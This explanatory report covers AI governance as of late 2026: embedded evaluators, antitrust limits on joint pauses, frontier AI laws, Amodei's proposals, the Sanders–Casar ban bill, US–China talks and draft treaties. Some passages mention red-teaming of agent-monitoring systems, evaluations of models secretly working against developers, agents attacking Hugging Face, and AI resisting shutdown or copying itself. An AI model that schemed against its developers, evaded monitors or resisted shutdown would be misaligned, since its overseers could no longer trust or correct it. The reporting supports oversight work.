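METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove information in a few narrow categories, and METR can object publicly to those cuts without revealing what they contained. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, has narrower access than METR and needs approval to publish.

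OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after a model's initial training.
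- Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that these terms fall short of what Altman promised.

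Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people, that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise, at least with METR, but Mowshowitz thinks both companies have fallen short of their promises because they want to protect their intellectual property.

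The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic requires that evaluators own no shares in it and don't depend on it financially. METR takes no payment for risk assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can risk displeasing a company. But a company can still decline to invite an evaluator back, and that threat matters most to evaluators whose work depends on access to models.

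Negotiations over the first agreements show why the rules on publication matter. Both companies promised evaluators editorial independence in September, but according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that more than 200 researchers have since signed an open letter asking for independent reviews, broad access and protection from retaliation.

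Even limited access has been useful. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new weaknesses, and so did a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. A company is unlikely to find all such flaws by itself and has little reason to publicise the ones it does find.

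Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank supervisor represents a public authority that can order the bank to change course, whereas METR can only publish its findings. If Anthropic broke a promise to pause, METR could report this publicly but could not stop the training run.

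METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could become something like the mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed. A mutual auditor must be able to warn one company about a danger found at another, but confidentiality rules limit what METR can share. At Anthropic, even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects aren't allowed to see the embedded team's work, and the companies have considered barring evaluators from serving at two labs at once. These restrictions protect trade secrets, which is a reasonable concern because METR had two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The companies would have to let METR pass on at least warnings about such dangers and agree in advance to act on them.

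### The Frontier Model Forum and a standards body

An industry body could pass on such warnings. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. That agreement covers part of the notification step.

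Alaga and Schuett wanted the Forum to require every member to report a failed test, and to pause when the Forum told it that another member's model had failed one. Members currently have no such duty. A company that disliked the rule could also leave, so the rule would work only if leaving hurt a company more than pausing, for instance because customers or insurers insisted on membership.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body for frontier AI. Such a body could settle questions that the pausing scheme leaves open, including which tests to use, what counts as failure and when two models are similar. Rivals would find it harder to dismiss a bad result if they had all accepted the test beforehand. But a testing standard does not by itself oblige anyone to stop, and companies writing the standard together may choose one that their current products already meet.

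### The antitrust problem

A joint pause is an agreement between competitors to produce less or delay production. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar rule. In 1969 the US government sued the large American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt and promised not to restrict that work.

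Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the association could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing was dangerous would be making a similar argument. They could argue that the scale of the risk makes their case different, but they could not count on a court agreeing.

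On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying customers. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development, and that this makes subscriptions worth less than they would be under full competition (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). A Claude subscriber, for example, would get improvements later for the same price.

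The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes. They reject a "shortcut" that replaces individual accountability with "collective restraint", a phrase quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

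The weak point in the plaintiffs' case is the alleged agreement. They rely largely on the public endorsements of Amodei's essay on 12 September, and also cite the employees' July statement. But a company can endorse an idea without promising to act on it, and American courts have generally required more than similar behaviour by rivals to infer a secret deal. The companies did not even behave similarly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay, and Google launched a series of models that autumn. The plaintiffs would also struggle to show how much better their subscriptions would have been without the alleged agreement.

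When the Associated Press reported the case the day after it was filed, the companies had not yet responded and the plaintiffs had only proposed the class. Before any trial, a judge would have to find that the complaint describes a plausible agreement. Even a weak case could make companies more cautious about discussing a joint pause, because plaintiffs who win an American antitrust case can recover three times their losses.

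Companies can still coordinate lawfully in several ways. They can lobby the government together for a binding rule, and American law protects this lobbying even when the rule would reduce competition. Each can also publish its own conditions for pausing without discussing them with rivals. If several companies separately promised to stop when a named auditor reported a certain danger, one report could stop them all. But a court might treat the promises as an agreement if the companies had arranged them in private.

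Alaga and Schuett also suggest that companies send warnings through an auditor, leave out commercially sensitive details, and never punish a company that refuses to take part. Using an intermediary does not fully protect companies from antitrust law. American courts found that Apple had organised an illegal agreement among publishers over e-book prices, even though Apple was not a publisher itself. An auditor who reports test results runs less legal risk than one who arranges when everyone will stop.

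Companies can also ask the US Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. A favourable answer reduces the risk of a government lawsuit but doesn't prevent customers from suing. A 1984 US law limits damages over joint safety research to the actual loss if the partners register their project. The law doesn't cover an agreement that keeps the partners from doing other research.

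Amodei wants the government to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies don't need to wait for an exemption to start giving one another confidence in their safety. He is probably right about testing, incident reports and embedded evaluators. A promise between rivals to stop training on the same date is much riskier, and companies would be wise to get a waiver or a law before making one.

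## What have governments required or agreed so far?

AI companies take a legal risk if they promise one another to stop training on the same date, but a government can order all developers in its territory to stop and punish any that refuse. Officials could use a particular law to do this only if it lets them stop training runs, rather than just block releases or make companies disclose information.

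A regulator that can only block releases can't prevent damage a model does before it is released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, ran on an unreleased research model, as The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* notes.

### Laws and accords so far

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Can it stop a training run? | Can it stop a release? | What developers must disclose |
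|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and enforcement powers in August 2026 | No explicit power | Yes, within the EU | Technical documents, risk assessments and serious incidents, to regulators |
| China's rules on generative AI | In force since August 2023 | No | Yes, for services offered to the Chinese public | Security assessments and details of algorithms, to regulators |
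| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | No | Safety plans and model reports, to the public; serious incidents, to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No | No | Much the same as in California |
| US executive order of June 2026 | In force, but voluntary | No | No | Nothing compulsory |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies signed in September 2026; not legally binding | No | No | Nothing compulsory |

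The EU's AI Act gives officials the strongest powers over frontier models. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", and it requires the developer to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

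However, these powers depend on the developer putting the model on the European market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, so officials may hear of a training run before it ends. But the Act does not explicitly let them stop the run, and it largely exempts models that a company uses only internally. An American developer could therefore train a model in the United States and use it to build a successor without consulting the Commission.

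California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its strictest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report on each new model and usually tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

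In 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to California's law, though New York requires developers to report incidents faster, within 72 hours. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

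Disclosure laws give outsiders evidence, but a company can treat them as a formality. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as proof that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real".

Federal measures are weaker still. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In September he signed the White House Accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei welcomed it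 but argued that even one company breaking its voluntary commitments would endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law that would go well beyond disclosure. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a Hot Air blog post hostile to the plan, lists them in some detail.

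Under the first principle, a company would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it. The company would disclose serious incidents publicly, but could give sensitive material to regulators or independent evaluators instead of publishing it. The EU and California mostly deal with models that companies offer to customers, so the main change would be the earlier deadline for risk assessments.

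The second principle would make testing compulsory. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. They would also attack a company's defences to see whether someone could steal its model weights or secret methods. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release, its internal use or even its training, after a set administrative procedure. No American law in the table above gives officials this power.

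Amodei's third principle would require every frontier company to host embedded evaluators, either government employees or staff of licensed private organisations. The evaluators would have legal backing, as bank supervisors do. The voluntary scheme lacks this backing, a gap that *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had criticised in September.

The fourth principle is to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. The law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen, before a significantly more capable frontier model could help improve later ones. There would probably be narrow exceptions for safety work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

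The wait would limit how many times a year one AI model could help build the next. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out about 26. But the wait would not limit how much better each generation is. A developer might improve its models in many small steps and claim that none was "significantly" more capable than the last, so the law would have to apply to the total improvement since the last wait.

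Under the fifth principle, an agency would decide which safety and security measures a company needed before its models could pass each capability threshold. It could block the training or use of any model that was too capable for the measures in place, even if the model posed no imminent danger. Amodei prefers this to a cap on training compute and suggests giving the job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body.

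How much this would slow AI development depends on what the agency requires. It might require that any model able to automate most AI research be protected against the most capable state hackers. RAND considers that level of security impossible at present, so the rule would halt development at that threshold until someone found a way to provide it. If the agency required only measures that companies already had, the law would not slow them down.

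Amodei adds two conditions, which Mowshowitz quotes and supports. The federal law should set a minimum and let states be stricter in most areas. It should also leave existing liability unchanged, so that a company that followed the rules could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness.

### The bill to outlaw superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. They want to ban superintelligence first and write the rules afterwards. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

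The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Developers would also have to pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal regulator was running and had set rules and a procedure for reviewing models. After that, they would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system.

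The scope of the permanent ban depends on the definition of superintelligence, which the sponsors have described in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from the announcement, included any AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Both also include any AI capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

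The earlier wording is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on the day of the announcement that GPT-6 Astra might count as artificial general intelligence. A prosecutor could argue that Astra already matches people across a broad range of tasks, and that the ban therefore applies to a model OpenAI is selling. The later wording makes that argument harder, but doesn't specify whether "human" means an average person or an expert.

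A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by scientists, would enforce the ban. It would monitor frontier models from development onwards, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke or tried to evade the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action forcing them to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

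| | Amodei's principles | The Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| What happens at first | Training continues unless an agency blocks it | Advanced AI development stops |
| What lifts a restriction | Better safeguards or the end of a waiting period | New federal rules and review; nothing lifts the ban on superintelligence |
| Who must show what | The agency must find a risk or a missing safeguard | The developer must win approval |
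| Action abroad | Export controls on China, along with talks | Export controls and agreements to ban superintelligence everywhere |

The pause would probably last longer than its description suggests, because the new department would have to open and then write its rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a much smaller agency, opened a year after Congress created it in 2010. The pause could therefore outlast the American lead over Chinese models. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would take effect whether or not other countries agree.

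Some AI company employees support the bill, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the present course. But the Los Angeles Times thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that could not agree on weaker rules. If it does not pass by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. Amodei's principles are not yet a bill.

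### Would Amodei's plan favour large companies?

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major American airline. It argues against Amodei that audits are a fixed cost. A $20 million annual audit would take 0.04% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in sales, but 20% for a start-up with $100 million.

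Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". David Sacks disagrees. In October he complained that Anthropic's draft bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The draft counts models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his estimate that the leading models now use about 100 times that amount.

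Sacks is right about the number. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second needs about 7 million hours to reach 10^25 FLOP. If renting the chip costs $2 an hour, the training run costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A run at 10^27 FLOP would cost about $1.4 billion.

But Congress could correct this fault in the draft without giving up the plan, by raising the threshold or adding a revenue test, as California did. Either change could exempt a small company with a dangerous model, so the lightest sensible rule for start-ups might be a short test for a few abilities, with full audits only for those that fail.

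David Sacks says that METR, which evaluates AI models, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). The American Conservative adds that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, the sister of its CEO. A law should not depend on a few evaluators with such close ties to the company they examine, though these ties do not show that METR has softened any finding.

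Government evaluators would have fewer such ties, but they might not stay. Karpf says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He expects that evaluators paid much less will either eventually apply for those jobs or be no match for the staff they supervise. A law requiring companies to admit evaluators would therefore also need to fund good salaries and restrict evaluators from moving to the companies.

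Sacks also argues that no new law is necessary. He says that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field, so they can slow down if they are frightened, and that the threat of lawsuits over harmful products already gives them a reason to be careful. In one post, he told them that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it" and that they should stop pretending they needed an antitrust exemption. But antitrust law makes such an agreement between the two leading companies risky.

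Liability encourages companies to prevent ordinary accidents, but it is much weaker against a catastrophe, because no company can pay more than it owns and nobody could sue after an extinction. Karpf notes that Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, has argued that the commission could enforce existing rules on the industry far more aggressively. That would help with harm to customers, but it would not give officials the power to stop AI training.

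The capture argument shows why outsiders should write the details, but the five principles could still be right, because a rule can both help Anthropic and reduce the danger.

### Is the plan too weak?

Other critics say Amodei would regulate too little. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams. He considers the proposed waiting periods of two or three months too short. He is right that they would do little to slow progress if a single generation of models can bring a very large gain, although an agency could lengthen them.

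Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reject model-by-model approval altogether. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell what dangers a model will pose later, so companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". The objection is strong because a false assurance could make people less careful than no assurance. It also applies to the Sanders–Casar bill once the pause ends, since the new department would have to approve models with the same imperfect tests.

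Amodei would reply that a full stop would deprive people of AI's benefits and let authoritarian states get ahead. Mowshowitz thinks this confuses whether a pause is desirable with whether it is achievable. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. If it would, Mowshowitz argues, Amodei's only objection is that he cannot get such a deal, and he should be trying to get one.

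Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI likes many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted is the October draft. That draft would override some state laws and let the government block models only when they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now opposes both provisions. He has promised to make the five principles one of his top priorities, and the obvious test of that promise is whether Anthropic publicly backs a bill that contains them.

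### What the United States and China have agreed

An American law would leave Chinese developers free to continue. The two governments began to address this problem when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. They agreed on a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

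The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The White House did not define an incident, which matters more than the difference over the name. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

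Trump and Xi met again in November, when China hosted the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had handled the preparatory talks in September, then told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, but both governments included it in their official accounts.

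| Point | Form | Does it limit AI development? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on risks and benefits | Written, September 2026 | No |
| Channel for reporting incidents | Written, September 2026 | No |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's spoken account, November 2026 | No; it concerns how armed forces use AI |

The two countries could exchange test methods and warn each other of every accident while both trained new models as fast as they could. With nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union likewise set up a hotline in 1963 but did not agree to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers until 1972. An AI channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if one country's runaway agents attacked the other's power grid and the attack looked like a military operation. Shared test methods would also help if the two governments later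 wanted to agree on a capability threshold.

According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, Amodei's September essay describes four levels of possible cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The agreements so far do not reach the first level, and the US government does not seem eager to go further. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it".

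Amodei also wants to keep China behind. He asks Congress to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access to data centres and make it harder to copy American models by training on their answers. He argues that a larger lead would give American companies room to be careful. China's foreign ministry answered his September essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Hot Air.

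The New Indian Express argues that this strategy neglects the other side's motives. It draws on the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, in which a country that is behind may speed up when the leader pauses. The country loses that temptation when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and cutting its chip supply does not increase that fear. Export controls could still reduce the damage if China refused to slow down, but they give Beijing no reason to agree to a slowdown and may make any American request for one look like a trick.

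### Wider international calls

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI developer or user may cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The call did not specify the limits, though its organisers gave examples such as AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without permission.

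With less than a month left, governments have reached no such agreement. Red lines may be easier to negotiate than a general slowdown because a country can give up self-copying AI without giving up better medicine or weather forecasts. Their weakness is that they allow development to continue right up to the line.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created two bodies that could help prepare for an agreement: a scientific panel of 40 experts to write yearly reports, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in which governments can discuss them. Neither can make binding rules, and both must leave out military uses. The United States rejects UN control of AI, and Stan notes that it has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. A UN agreement would not address most of the danger without the United States, which hosts most frontier developers.

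In late 2026 the British prime minister called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, a proposal that Demis Hassabis endorsed. Britain has some standing to host such talks, since it held the Bletchley summit and its AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the developers' consent, but it has no law that would let it stop a training run. Almost any government can accept human control as an aim, but governments can still disagree about what it requires. Trump and Xi could both sign a pact that covered only military decisions, but one that barred AI systems from designing their successors without human approval would restrict what American and Chinese companies are doing now.

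## What would a binding international agreement contain?

Beyond a promise of human control, a binding agreement needs terms that an official can apply. They must specify what developers may not do, who decides whether they have done it, and what happens to those who have. Three published designs answer these questions very differently. One bans large training runs, another allows them unless an audit finds too much risk, and the third lets AI advance to the level of the best human experts but no further.

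### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest design. It was published in November by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the extinction risk from AI, and contains fifteen articles of treaty text with a commentary on each. It defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much more progress would produce one, so the agreement sets its limits well below that level.

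| Training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, written consent of American and Chinese inspectors | A week to two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | More than two years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | More than ten weeks |

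Any cluster larger than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. This rule supports the training limits, because a developer using the largest unmonitored cluster allowed would need two years to reach the banned level.

These limits are low by current standards. If David Sacks is right that the leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, the ban starts at a thousandth of that. Companies could keep selling the models they have, but they could not train a replacement of the same size.

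A cap on compute would become less effective as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model as capable as today's largest could be trained within the limit in just over six years. A single invention can also reduce the compute needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

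The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and better AI chips or ways of making them. Officials would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars, would remain legal.

That line is hard to draw, because a better training method found while building a medical model may also improve general-purpose models. The closest precedent is a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The US Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech. Knowledge of AI is also much more widespread than knowledge of nuclear weapons. About 4.8 million people have taken one popular online course in machine learning. One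 reply is that only about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies and that most researchers want to obey the law. That reply is fair for the next few years, but it would be weaker if a small group could make progress with ordinary computers.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. A technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work. In an emergency, the Director-General could change the compute limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

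The authors do not expect governments to sign all this immediately, so they sketch six stages:

1. The United States and China renounce certain uses of AI, including first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports and announce major training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and try out ways of checking them.
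4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on alignment, and governments prepare for problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 is a small part of the second stage. The fourth stage would take longer than the treaty text allows. Members would have 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the limit, but the paper's timetable leaves clusters of about 16 chips unregistered until the second year.

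### A treaty that stops training when an audit fails

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, March 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a milder treaty. Developers could still train models above a compute threshold, but only under close supervision. Auditors would examine the model, the company's protection against theft, and its risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could order a pause if it judged the risk unacceptable.

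Some proposals start regulating models at 10^21 FLOP and others only at 10^25, a ten-thousandfold range. The choice of threshold matters less in a conditional treaty than in a ban, because setting it too low would subject harmless models to unnecessary audits rather than stop them altogether.

The weakness of this treaty is that it depends on good audits. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's admission that its tests can't certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model can pass a test of biological knowledge and still be unable to help anyone build a weapon, a problem Anthropic also ran into.

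The treaty's effect therefore depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. If the institutes had to show that a model was dangerous, they could seldom order a pause before something went wrong. If developers had to show that it was safe, nobody could yet meet a strict standard, and the treaty would work much like a ban. Westover and Sheffield's objection to Amodei's plan, that regulators would approve models whose dangers they could not detect, applies here too.

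The institutes would also have to trust one another. Some tests require access to a model's weights and a security clearance, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country. American officials would then have to accept a Chinese finding that a Chinese model was safe, and vice versa. When the treaty was proposed, China had no official institute, although researchers had identified five organisations that together did similar work.

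### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published a third design, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026. It is a year-by-year story, presented as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the story, AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 American election, and the United States and China make a deal in 2029. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes an agreement under which two countries would jointly supervise AI development until AI matched the top human experts in 2035. They would then pause development to work on safety, and resume in 2040. Under the agreement, 98.5% of AI chips would be in audited data centres called "whitesites". Companies would have to reveal how they train their models, so that none could hide a dangerous breakthrough.

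*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a plan he co-wrote. Each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check that it did, with no global regulator. The deal would begin with the United States and China, then extend to every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain.

Plan A and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, by Scher and colleagues, differ most over when to stop. The institute's draft would halt development before AI can automate AI research. Plan A would allow AI that matches the top experts in every field, which could also do AI research. Governments would therefore have to control how people used existing models during the pause, as well as what they trained. Controlling use is harder, because a data centre can run the same model to write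 advertisements or to design its successor.

In return, safety researchers could study much stronger models and use them as assistants. Scher and colleagues call relying on such help an irresponsible gamble, because the first human-level systems might not be trustworthy and, even if they were, might be unable to solve the problem quickly. Whether Plan A stops too late depends largely on whether people can control expert-level AI, which nobody has yet been able to test.

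Dave Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A assumes the American government can direct companies as China's does, and that China can be as open to auditors as the United States. Outside experts could tell an agency what a company was doing, but they would not give it the legal power to stop the company. This gap is serious in the United States, where no federal law currently lets officials halt a training run.

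| | Draft agreement, 2025 | Conditional treaty, 2025 | Plan A, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids | Training above 10^24 FLOP; research towards superintelligence; large undeclared chip clusters | Training above a compute threshold if audits find unacceptable risk | AI beyond the top-expert level until 2040; release of open-weight models |
| Permits | Existing models, small training runs and specialised AI | Any training that the auditors accept | Supervised scaling until 2035; use of expert-level AI |
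| Who must join | The United States and China first, then nearly everyone | Every country that hosts frontier developers | The United States and China first, then other AI and chip powers |
| Who decides | The two founders, each with a veto | A network of safety institutes | Each government, for its own companies |
| What triggers action | A run above the limit, hidden chips or banned research | The compute threshold triggers audits; a bad result triggers a pause | Reaching the agreed level triggers the pause; a breach can lead to the destruction of new data centres |

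### One training run under each design

Suppose an American company plans a training run of about 10^28 FLOP, ten times larger than any before it. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, the run would take the equivalent of a million H100s about four months.

The draft agreement would prohibit this run, which is 10,000 times over the limit, and the US government would have a duty to prevent it. Inspectors would already be at the data centre. They need to be there beforehand because a million chips would pass the limit in about 17 minutes.

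The case is harder if the US government supports the company. China could lodge a complaint, which the United States would have to acknowledge within 36 hours. It would then have to explain the run within five days of the complaint. After five days, the run would have used more than 400 times the permitted compute. The Executive Council could declare a violation or order a special inspection only if both founders agreed, so the United States could block either step. China could still impose sanctions. As a last resort, it could sabotage or bomb the data centre without the Council's permission. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but China could veto any finding against itself.

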